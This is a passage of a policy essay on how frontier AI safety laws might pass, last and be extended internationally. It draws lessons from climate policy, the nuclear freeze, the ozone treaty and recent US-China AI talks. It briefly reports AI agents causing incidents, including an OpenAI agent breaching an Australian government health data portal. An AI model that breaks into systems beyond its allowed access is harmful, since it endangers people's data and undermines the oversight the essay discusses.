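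The Fairshake model is meant to keep legislators silent, which is the hardest effect to detect because a legislator who decides not to write an AI bill leaves no record. Researchers could still count how often members mentioned frontier AI in speeches, bills and campaign material before and after the Bores primary, and see whether those with a difficult primary ahead became quieter relative to other members. They would have to allow for the Hugging Face breach, which came less than a month after the primary and gave everyone a reason to talk about AI. Private interviews with legislative staff could also help, because staff know which bills their employers considered and dropped.

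## Making a policy last: what climate policy shows

A campaign may help elect legislators who pass the law it wants, but their successors can repeal it. Whether they do depends partly on policy feedback, the process by which a law in force creates its own supporters or opponents. Climate advocates have spent decades trying to pass and keep laws against a distant danger. Since 2009, a major climate bill has failed in Congress, and voters or governments have turned against carbon taxes in France, Canada and Washington State. Congress also passed the largest climate law in American history, then dismantled much of it within three years.

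### A bargain among insiders

Under cap-and-trade, a government limits total emissions, gives away or sells permits up to that limit, and lowers the limit over time. A company that can cut emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't. Congress used the method against acid rain in 1990, and it cost less than expected. By 2008 both presidential candidates supported some version of it for greenhouse gases.

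More than two dozen chief executives and the heads of large environmental groups negotiated a joint plan through the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, expecting the companies to bring Republican votes. The House passed the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212 on 26 June 2009, but the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. The majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote, and by then no Republican senator would support any version.

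In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol compared this campaign with the one for health reform, which succeeded in the same Congress. Health reformers had a network called Health Care for America Now, which raised $47 million to organise unions and community groups across the country. Each member of its steering committee had to lend two staff and contribute at least $500,000 in money or other resources. When the provision the network most wanted, a public insurance plan, was dropped from the bill, its local groups kept pressing representatives to pass the rest.

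Climate donors spent far more, but mostly on experts, lobbying and advertisements. One group sent about 200 organisers to 28 states, but started only after the House vote. Its advertisements promised better jobs and less pollution without explaining what the bill would do for a family. Opponents, by contrast, claimed that each family would pay up to $3,100 a year more for energy. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 per cent of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

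Skocpol also thinks the bargain was lopsided. A company could negotiate inside the partnership while its trade association lobbied against the result, so it did well either way. The environmental groups needed a deal and had no alternative, so they kept conceding free permits. Safety advocates face a similar problem. OpenAI agreed with the general idea of pacing AI development, although its president had been a leading donor to Leading the Future. Before making concessions for a developer's support, advocates could ask whether its executives and trade associations will support the bill too.

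Skocpol's critics made two main objections. Eric Pooley, who wrote a book about the campaign and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, argued in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that the partnership was the main reason the bill passed the House. He says its members always knew they needed public pressure too, but the opportunity after the 2008 election was too brief to build a movement. Some environmental groups with strong local networks also stayed out because they disliked the bill. If he is right, local activists may have stayed out because of the concessions that kept companies in the partnership.

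Michael Grunwald, writing in Time, objected that health reform had also succeeded through backroom deals. The White House made deals to keep drug and insurance companies quiet and gave wavering senators what they asked for. He found no evidence in Skocpol's report that the local network had changed a single vote, and the Senate insiders she interviewed had dismissed the network. He thought the climate bill failed because several Democrats from coal and oil states would never vote for it.

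Skocpol replied in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted in April 2009 to rule out passing climate legislation with a simple majority. She took this as proof that the plan was bad from the start, because only pressure from their own states could have moved those senators. But the vote also fits Grunwald's view that nothing could have moved them.

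Lobbying by listed companies also cut the bill's chances by an estimated 13 percentage points, according to an economic analysis by Ashwin Rode and a colleague described in *Learning from past climate policy failures*. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 per cent of all lobbying spending in those two years.

Grunwald is right that Skocpol didn't show that local organising passed the health law. The climate bill is better evidence for the narrower claim that support from some companies doesn't win over their usual political allies. We can therefore infer little from Amodei's backing for federal rules about how Republican senators will vote. But cap-and-trade would have raised energy bills, while a frontier safety law would have no visible cost for most households, so insiders have a better chance of passing an audit requirement than they had of passing a carbon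 price.

### Costs that voters can see

The French government had been raising its carbon tax on fuel every year. It planned to raise the tax on diesel by another 6.5 cents a litre in January 2019, partly through a separate diesel increase. In November 2018, protesters in the yellow safety vests that French drivers must carry began blocking roads, and the government cancelled the increase within weeks. Most of the carbon tax revenue had gone into the general budget, so drivers paid more for fuel and received no cheque in return.

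Returning the revenue to households might not have been enough to win support for a carbon tax in France. Soon after the yellow vest protests, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed French people about a carbon tax that would return all its revenue in equal payments to every adult. Douenne reports that 70 per cent of households would have gained money, but only 10 per cent of respondents supported it. *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022) finds that respondents overestimated their losses, wrongly thought the policy would hit the poor hardest, and didn't believe it would help the environment. Changing those beliefs could raise support substantially, but people who distrust a government are unlikely to believe its estimates of what they would gain.

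Campaigners in Washington State proposed a carbon price twice, changing how the revenue would be used to win over different voters. Their 2016 initiative would have taxed carbon at $15 a tonne at first and returned the revenue through a lower sales tax, a business tax cut and payments to low-income workers. It was meant to appeal to conservatives because it would not expand government. Unions and several groups on the left refused to support it because it paid for no clean energy, and 59 per cent of voters rejected it. The 2018 version had a similar starting price but spent the revenue on clean energy, forests and the communities most affected by pollution. Unions, tribes and environmental groups backed it. Oil companies paid for most of a $31 million campaign against it, and 57 per cent of voters rejected it.

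Two quite different coalitions therefore ended up less than three points apart. The electorates and the opponents' spending also differed, so we can't isolate the effect of redesigning the tax. In 2021 Washington's legislature passed a cap-and-trade law without asking voters. Opponents blamed the law for higher petrol prices, but when voters had the chance to repeal it in 2024, 62 per cent voted to keep it. By then the law was paying for buses, ferries and credits on some households' electricity bills. Voters seem to have been more willing to keep a carbon price that was already providing benefits than to approve one in advance, though the law's defenders also had far more money than its opponents.

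Canada's federal government priced carbon openly and returned most of the money to households, as a careful designer would suggest. The charge started at $20 a tonne in 2019 and had reached $80 by 2024. The following table shows one year at the $80 rate for a hypothetical family of four in an Ontario city.

| | Canadian dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Charge on 2,500 litres of petrol, at 17.61 cents a litre | 440 |
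| Charge on 2,200 cubic metres of heating gas, at 15.25 cents | 336 |
| Sales tax on the charge, and dearer goods (assumed) | 200 |
| **Total cost** | **976** |
| Rebate | 1,120 |
| **Net gain** | **144** |

The family gains $12 a month, but sees the cost far more often than the benefit. If it buys 50 litres of petrol at a time, it pays about $8.80 in carbon charges at each of 50 fill-ups a year, while the rebate arrives four times a year. If a war abroad also raises the price of petrol by 10 cents a litre, the family pays another $250 a year and may blame the tax for all of it.

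Many Canadians didn't know how much they were getting in rebates. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same people before and after the first rebates. Only 55 per cent of Ontarians knew they had received one, and respondents there underestimated the average amount by about 32 per cent. If the family in the table made the same mistake, it would think its rebate was $762 and that the policy cost it $214 a year.

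Mildenberger and colleagues tried correcting the mistake by showing a random half of 605 people a mock-up of their own tax return with the true rebate. Support for the carbon price didn't change, and people who saw the figure became more likely to think they were losing money, especially Conservative Party supporters. Perhaps the rebate still looked small compared with the cost they imagined. A similar experiment in Switzerland raised support for the existing scheme, but not for a higher tax.

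Skocpol had recommended rebate cheques that voters would be sure to notice. Canada first paid its rebates as credits on tax returns, which wasn't a fair test of her idea. From 2022 the government paid them directly into bank accounts four times a year, which was closer to what she had recommended. But opponents were campaigning to "axe the tax" while inflation was high, and the government damaged its own case in 2023 by exempting heating oil, which mostly helped the Atlantic provinces. Opponents could also cite the Parliamentary Budget Officer's estimates that many families would be worse off once slower economic growth was counted, though he later had to correct these because they included a separate charge on industry. Within weeks of becoming prime minister, Mark Carney ended the consumer charge from 1 April 2025 but kept the price on large industrial emitters, which motorists don't see.

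The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap-and-trade post-mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) blamed the American bill's failure on concealing its cost. Canada's experience suggests that a visible price can fail too, even with good rebates.

Safety rules for frontier models have an advantage here, because their costs fall on a few companies. But if a regulator suspended a model, people who use it every day at work would notice at once, just as drivers notice the price of fuel. The more people depend on these models, the harder it will be to keep a law that lets regulators suspend them.

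### Subsidies first, rules later

*Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), by Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey and colleagues, proposes that governments first subsidise wind and solar power or make utilities buy some. The profits go to a small number of firms, which therefore have good reason to organise, as Olson would expect. As these firms grow, they lobby for stricter climate policy because it hurts their competitors. The government can then put a price on carbon with that industry's support.

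The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 tested the first step on a very large scale. Democrats passed it without any Republican votes. It offered tax credits for producing clean power, building factories and buying electric cars, worth up to $730 billion over ten years by one estimate. Investment in low-carbon technology was 71 per cent higher in the two years after the law than in the two years before, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments*. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* reports that Republican districts stood to receive 85 per cent of the investment and 68 per cent of the jobs. The law's supporters hoped these benefits would lead Republicans to defend it.

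In January 2025, Mihan and Fankhauser named 32 House Republicans who could resist a full repeal, partly because of the money flowing into their districts (*Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?*, 2025). In March, 21 House Republicans wrote to a committee chairman asking him to preserve the clean energy credits. According to The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters' Wishes on Clean Energy*, they then supported the bill that cut the credits.

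The House first passed Trump's budget bill in May, by 215 votes to 214 (Inside Climate News, *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*). Any one of its Republican supporters could have defeated it by voting no. Axios' *Clean energy's political test looms now that Trump bill is law* (2025) reported that 13 of them voted yes but urged the Senate to soften it. The final House vote in July was 218 to 214. pv magazine lists only two Republicans who voted no, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Thomas Massie of Kentucky. Massie's long-standing objection was to the national debt, so at most one House Republican voted no to protect clean energy.

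The new plants may still have had some influence despite these votes. Congress ended the main wind and solar credits years early but kept support for nuclear power and some other technologies, and worried Republicans may have helped in private to save that support. The bill also contained most of their president's programme, including his tax cuts, so defending a local battery factory would have meant blocking all of that too.

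Local industry has mattered more when less was at stake. In a CSIS article, the political scientist Nathan Mariano examines a 2023 House vote on whether to allow new tariffs on imported solar panels. Twelve Democrats broke with President Biden to support the tariffs. Democrats were more than twice as likely to support them for each additional solar factory in their district. Companies that install imported panels had no measurable influence on the vote. Mariano suggests that members could break with Biden more easily because the solar industry was divided, so neither side looked like the clean-energy side.

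Voters also gave little credit to the politicians who passed the law. DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* describes three 2024 surveys by Alexander Gazmararian, Nathan Jensen and Dustin Tingley, with more than 5,000 respondents in total. People who lived near a clean-energy project were more likely to know about it but no more likely to credit Biden. Overall, 49 per cent thought their governor was at least partly responsible for such projects, and 41 per cent thought Biden was. Company executives had mostly thanked state and local officials, and Biden himself said little about individual projects after the first months.

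Studies differ somewhat on whether green investment wins political support. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compares counties that received investment with similar ones that didn't, and finds no consistent reward or punishment for politicians in 2024. Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, also finds no general effect, but does find a shift of two to three points toward the Democrats in places hit by both lost manufacturing and the move away from fossil fuels. However, *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) finds that areas with a bonus credit got 33 per cent more renewable investment than comparable counties, and that support for renewable-energy policy rose more there, especially among Republicans.

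These results are compatible because people can come to like wind farms without basing their votes on them, just as most Americans support AI rules but few vote on that issue. The clean-energy law also had less than three years to work. Many of the factories companies had announced had no workers yet, so there were no employees there to ask senators to protect their jobs.

Obama's health law lasted better. Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency in 2017 and had promised for years to repeal it, but their last attempt failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. By then, repeal would have taken insurance away from millions of people. Those people would have noticed the loss, whereas few would have known which tax credit had paid for a nearby factory.

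How long a law lasts depends on how it was passed as well as on its benefits. Democrats passed the climate law as a budget bill, so Republicans could use the same simple-majority procedure to cut it. Frontier safety rules will normally need 60 Senate votes to pass, but opponents would then need 60 to repeal them. This is a practical reason to make concessions to win bipartisan support. A hostile administration could still choose not to enforce the rules.

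### How doubt turned into a party position

Opponents of climate policy only had to make the science look unsettled for legislators to be able to put off acting; they didn't have to persuade most people that warming was a hoax. Skocpol cites a study by Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman of 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that were sceptical of environmental problems. In 130 cases, a conservative think tank had sponsored the book or had ties to an author. The think tanks were reusing methods that had worked for tobacco companies, and their authors wrote newspaper articles and appeared regularly on television. Working through think tanks also put some distance between the arguments and the fossil-fuel companies that helped to pay for them.

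Over the same period the parties in Congress moved far apart. The League of Conservation Voters scores each member from 0 to 100 by how often they vote for the environmental side. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Ordinary voters stayed much closer. From the mid-1990s to 2006, Democrats and Republicans differed by 10 to 15 points on whether the government was spending too little on the environment.

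Republican voters' views shifted later. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) recounts Skocpol's evidence that Fox News's first story on a major United Nations climate report in 2007 was neutral, but that the channel began attacking climate science the same night and continued for months as those views shifted. The timing doesn't prove that Fox caused the shift. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, had become the public face of the issue with a documentary the year before, and that alone may have made many Republicans suspicious.

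Republican and Democratic representatives split on the environment while their voters were still fairly close. That should worry AI safety advocates, who often point out that voters in the two parties are about equally concerned about AI. Votes in Congress are a better early warning of a partisan split than polls. If Republicans who once supported AI safety bills start voting against similar ones, a survey that still shows agreement among voters shouldn't reassure advocates.

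Governments can also delay by waiting for other countries to act. In July 1997 the Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries. Senators who cared about the climate could support this, since a treaty without China would have done less good, but the resolution also gave opponents an argument they could use for years. People make a similar argument when they say that America can't restrain its AI companies unless China does the same. They may be sincere and even correct, so advocates need to answer the argument rather than accuse them of bad faith.

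They should be equally careful about calling AI sceptics "deniers". Climate scientists could point to measured temperatures and a well-understood physical cause. Nobody has comparable evidence about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and many people who doubt it take no money from AI companies. Exxon is a closer parallel. Its own scientists accurately projected global warming from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. Mandatory incident reports would make it harder for an AI company to withhold what it knows from the public.

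### Who would play the part of the solar industry?

People writing about AI governance have mostly borrowed from the scientific side of climate policy. In October 2023, former Google head Eric Schmidt and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman called for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research for governments. Yoshua Bengio has since led an International AI Safety Report that does part of this job. Such a panel can tell officials what experts agree on. But Fox attacked the climate panel's 2007 report, so an authoritative summary won't keep an issue out of party politics.

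Meckling's sequence depends on companies that earn more when the rules get stricter. A solar company fits because it sells a substitute for coal power. AI safety has no obvious counterpart, since no separate product does what a frontier model does without the danger. Anthropic comes closest to offering one, but it also trains frontier models and would bear the cost of many safety rules itself. It resembles the power companies in the 2009 climate partnership more than a solar company.

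Auditors would also have a reason to defend laws like Illinois' SB 315 or the FRONTIER Act, because they would lose customers if the laws were repealed. But if ten developers each paid $10 million a year for audits, the whole auditing industry would earn $100 million, less than the $125 million that a handful of donors have given to Leading the Future. And auditors get paid whether or not they find anything. They might lobby for more frequent audits while opposing a regulator's right to choose the auditor, which would add paperwork while making AI less safe.

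Security companies are larger and already have political influence. They would gain from rules that require developers to protect their models from theft and contain their agents. But they also want powerful models for their own work, without the kind of safety filters that hampered Hugging Face's investigation of its breach. So a security firm might support strict rules on how developers store their models but oppose limits on what the models may do.

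Insurers would come closest to wanting less risk, since they pay when something goes wrong. An insurer could charge a careless developer more, or refuse to cover it until it improved its testing. This works only if developers are liable for damage, because a company that can't be made to pay doesn't need much insurance. So Newsom's veto of SB 1047 also delayed the growth of a possible ally. Insurers also can't cover a loss larger than everything they own. Congress dealt with this problem for nuclear power in 1957 by capping what plant owners would have to pay, and AI companies might ask for the same.

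These industries could help protect an audit or liability law, but they have little reason to support a halt, which would put their customers out of business. For stronger measures, advocates will probably have to rely on people and public bodies rather than companies. Parents would notice if Congress repealed a chatbot law that protected their children. Public bodies with their own staff and budget, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, may also outlast the ministers who created them. A combined law like the one Fiefia proposed in Utah could be harder to repeal, as well as harder to vote against, if opponents can't cut one part and leave the other.

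### Speed, numbers and measurement

Climate coalitions took a long time to build. Germany started guaranteeing prices for renewable power in 1991, and the European Union's carbon market opened in 2005. In the United States, 13 years passed between the House vote on cap-and-trade and the Inflation Reduction Act. Many safety advocates think they have much less time, so they can't count on subsidising an ally now and asking for its help in the 2030s. They would have to put benefits and restrictions in the same bill, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act tried to do by offering companies a national standard.

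The small number of AI developers makes regulation easier. A climate law has to change how millions of companies and billions of people use energy, while a law on frontier AI may apply to fewer than ten companies. A regulator can know each of them well, and one company's decision can make a difference, as when Anthropic delayed its next model. But a few rich companies can also organise against a law much faster than millions of drivers can. The advantage will also shrink as training gets cheaper and more developers can build dangerous models.

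Measurement may be the hardest difference to overcome. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can tax it, cap it and report each year whether emissions are falling. Catastrophic risk has no such unit, and computing power is a poor substitute. Even after a good year, defenders of a frontier AI law can't cite a figure like the tonnes of emissions a climate law prevented. They can say only that no catastrophe happened, which their opponents had also predicted. They would have a better case if the law required assessors to publish the faults they found and which of them the developer fixed before release.

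## Reaching limits that several countries accept: nuclear arms and the ozone layer

A national law doesn't bind developers abroad, even if it survives every change of government. Many safety advocates think such laws will fail if rival countries race ahead, which is why both the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Team Human ask for international action. Governments have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles, and two dozen countries signed a treaty to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

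### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, wrote a short "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and new missiles and aircraft to carry them. Under her proposal, each side had to be able to check that the other had stopped. People could understand the proposal without knowing the differences between missiles.

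Supporters of a nuclear freeze began with local votes. In November 1980 voters in three state senate districts of western Massachusetts backed the freeze, although many towns in those districts chose Ronald Reagan for president on the same day. About 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed it in March 1982. On 12 June about a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in the country until then. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and only Arizona rejected it.

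These votes couldn't block weapons, but they showed members of Congress what their own constituents wanted, which a national petition can't do. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. Amendments to the 1983 version would have ended the freeze if arms reductions didn't follow within a set time. The resolution was also non-binding, and three weeks later the House released money for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate rejected the freeze in October.

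Reagan had meanwhile taken up the campaign's language. In March 1982 he endorsed a rival resolution for a freeze "at equal and sharply reduced levels" of weapons. In practice this let the United States keep building until the Soviet Union agreed to reductions. Reagan argued that an immediate freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage, and that cutting arsenals was better than freezing them. In April he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

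A voter who wanted fewer nuclear weapons could now support either side. In 1984, polls showed that more than 70 per cent of Americans favoured a freeze, but Walter Mondale, the Democrat who endorsed it, lost 49 states to Reagan. The freeze campaign then shrank, and in 1987 it merged with an older peace group.

### Did the movement bring about the missile treaty?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. The outcome differed from the freeze that Forsberg had proposed: the United States had first deployed new missiles in Europe, despite enormous protests there, and both countries continued to test and build other nuclear weapons.

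In *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), the historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for limits on nuclear arms. Reagan took office hostile to arms control, but in November 1981, weeks after huge demonstrations in European capitals, he offered to cancel planned American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Wittner also shows that Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, listened to Western scientists and peace campaigners.

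John Lewis Gaddis, a historian of the Cold War, gives more credit to Reagan's strategy of building up American forces and then negotiating. If he is right, a successful freeze campaign might have prevented the treaty, because Reagan would have had no new missiles to trade away. Paul Lettow argues in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) that Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons anyway. Gorbachev also needed to reduce military spending, and he made the treaty possible by dropping his demand that it also limit American missile defences.

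In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly that protest helped bring American governments to the negotiating table. This argument fits the timing best, because the movement was strong when Reagan made his 1981 offer and weak when he signed the treaty. Some of his officials had expected Moscow to refuse the offer, so protesters may have helped produce a proposal that only a later Soviet leader would accept.

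### Why countries joined the ozone agreement

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling every spring by far more than anyone had predicted.

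A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop if credible evidence showed that CFCs were dangerous, but it spent the following years opposing new rules. In September 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. It had said that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence didn't justify a phase-out. Three weeks later, and days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

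Concern about the science and hope of selling substitutes could both explain DuPont's change. The company also faced the prospect of stricter American rules, which would have left its foreign competitors free to keep selling CFCs. A credible threat of national regulation can therefore make a company want a treaty.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed richer countries to halving their CFC use by the end of the century. Poorer countries could wait ten years. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the agreement. They later stopped selling CFCs to those countries and restricted trade in products such as refrigerators. In 1990 members agreed to a full phase-out and set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs.

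A simplified example with one rich and one poor country illustrates the penalties and payments. Suppose that phasing out CFCs costs either country 6. Each phase-out, whichever country does it, is worth 10 to the rich country and 3 to the poor one. The agreement adds a trade penalty of 2 for a country that stays out while the other joins, and a payment of 2 from the rich country to the poor one if both join.

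| Who joins | Before: rich, poor | After: rich, poor |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 14, 0 | 12, 2 |
| Only the rich country | 4, 3 | 4, 1 |
| Only the poor country | 10, −3 | 8, −3 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The rich country does better by joining, whatever the poor country does. Without a penalty or a payment, the poor country gets 3 by staying out and 0 by joining, so it stays out. A penalty alone would reduce the 3 to 1, which is still better than joining. A payment alone would raise the value of joining to 2, still less than the 3 from staying out. With both, joining is worth 2 and staying out is worth 1, so the poor country joins. The rich country also gains, since it gets 12 after making the payment instead of the 4 it would get by acting alone.

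The example matches the United States' position fairly well. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an official estimate that phasing out CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if it acted alone. With the treaty, the estimated benefits rose to about $3.6 trillion. China and India, however, held out for money. The new fund started with $160 million for three years, to rise to $240 million if they joined, and both had joined by 1992.

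The scientific findings and the substitutes for CFCs made a phase-out worthwhile for the richest countries. The payments were probably decisive for China and India. The trade penalties mattered most to countries that exported goods containing CFCs. Because these measures worked together, nobody can say exactly how many countries each one persuaded to join.

### How AI compares

Fewer than ten companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable AI models, which could make limits easier to agree on. Chip production is even more concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. But the number of AI developers will grow as training gets cheaper.

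Violations of a limit on AI would be much harder to detect than violations of the nuclear or ozone treaties. American inspectors monitored a Soviet missile factory for 13 years under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Illegal CFCs end up in the air, where scientists in any country can measure them. Even so, emissions of one CFC had been rising for about five years before scientists reported it in 2018, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Satellites can find a large data centre, and its power use shows that it is running, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need access to the chips or their records, which rival governments have never given each other. A limit on the largest training runs would still be easier to check than a rule on how carefully companies contain their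 AI agents.

There is no safer product that does the same job as a frontier model. Under a freeze on new models, customers could keep using existing ones, but developers would have no substitute to sell, whereas DuPont had replacement chemicals.

Compensation would also be a different problem for AI. The ozone fund paid for items such as new factory equipment, whose cost can be calculated. A freeze on AI would do the most harm to whichever country was behind, because it would preserve the other's lead. China would probably want something in return, such as access to American chips.

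The United States already restricts China's chip supply, but unlike the countries that faced ozone penalties, China has no AI agreement it could join to end the restrictions. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If he does so without asking for a limit on AI in return, he will have made a concession that might have secured one.

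This bargaining power may also shrink. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind". If so, the United States still has time to offer chips as part of a deal.

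### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

If an American law delayed every new model by a year, Chinese developers could use that year to overtake American ones, and their models might be no safer. The world would then face the same danger, but the United States would have less influence over it. Bessent makes the related argument that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is a good reason to oppose an open-ended halt by the United States alone.

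It is a much weaker reason to oppose audits or incident reports, which take little time. Some safety rules would help the United States compete. The White House has accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A developer that rushes ahead with poor security may therefore speed up China's progress as well as its own.

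Whether the United States can delay longer and stay ahead depends on the size of its lead. A country that is nine months ahead could test for three months and still be ahead, but a country with a two-month lead could not. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that the United States has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Safety advocates can support chip controls to lengthen the lead and allow more time for caution, but the controls also make China less willing to cooperate. Its foreign and commerce ministries objected when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

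A more basic reply is that no country wins the race if it can't control what it builds. If both governments expect to control a superintelligent model, each may want to keep going whatever the other does, just as the poor country in the example at first preferred to stay out. If both expect to lose control of it, each would rather stop if the other does too, and they then only need a way to check that the other has stopped. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that neither side would win a nuclear war, but governments have no such shared view of AI. Better evidence about loss of control could therefore do more for an agreement than appeals to trust.

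Most advocates of an AI slowdown want it to bind China too. Nuclear freeze campaigners likewise included the Soviet Union in every version of their demand, yet Reagan still warned that their proposal would favour Moscow. Advocates who call for a "mutual" slowdown will probably have to explain how inspections would work.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start government talks on AI. The two governments held the first talks in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This link to trade makes the talks vulnerable to trade disputes, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

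On 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The two governments then announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't say which incidents would count or what each side would disclose.

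Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that an agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. But he said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, and California's SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, so the US government might not know about an incident it should warn China about.

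Bessent described broader plans on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also mentioned possible subjects such as agents that nobody can control and terrorists obtaining cyber or biological weapons (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Safety advocates worry about these dangers most, so the agenda is better than the September announcement suggested.

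In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned that commanders under pressure may rely on a machine's recommendations. The machine could then in effect make the decisions even with a human involved.

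Both governments now talk about human control, much as Reagan talked about a freeze, but neither has agreed to stop building anything. A campaign that asks only for "human control" could find that both governments already say they support it, so advocates need to say which models or training runs they want to limit.

Another round of talks was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from 聯合新聞網, but neither side appears to have announced any result. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. McGuire thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the September outcome. Still, modest contacts can come before larger agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles.

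### What other countries could do

Accidents can also harm countries that have no frontier developers. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, but the planned channel between Washington and Beijing wouldn't require either government to warn Australia. Other governments could agree on a common reporting rule for any developer that sells in their markets. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. If Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain adopted the same definitions and shared the reports, companies would fill in one form and every participating government would be warned.

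Among these countries, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also supply much of the equipment, chips and memory that AI developers need. Together they could sell only to data centres whose owners register them and accept inspections. Countries that host data centres could require the same for a building permit. But Taiwan relies on American military support, and all of these governments would risk losing sales and facing American retaliation, so they are more likely to agree on registration than on a halt.

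Poorer countries can bargain with both China and the United States. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Such countries could offer to support inspections or limits in return for access to safe models and help using them, as China and India did when they bargained over the ozone fund. China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, but Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so a treaty that includes the United States is unlikely while he is president.

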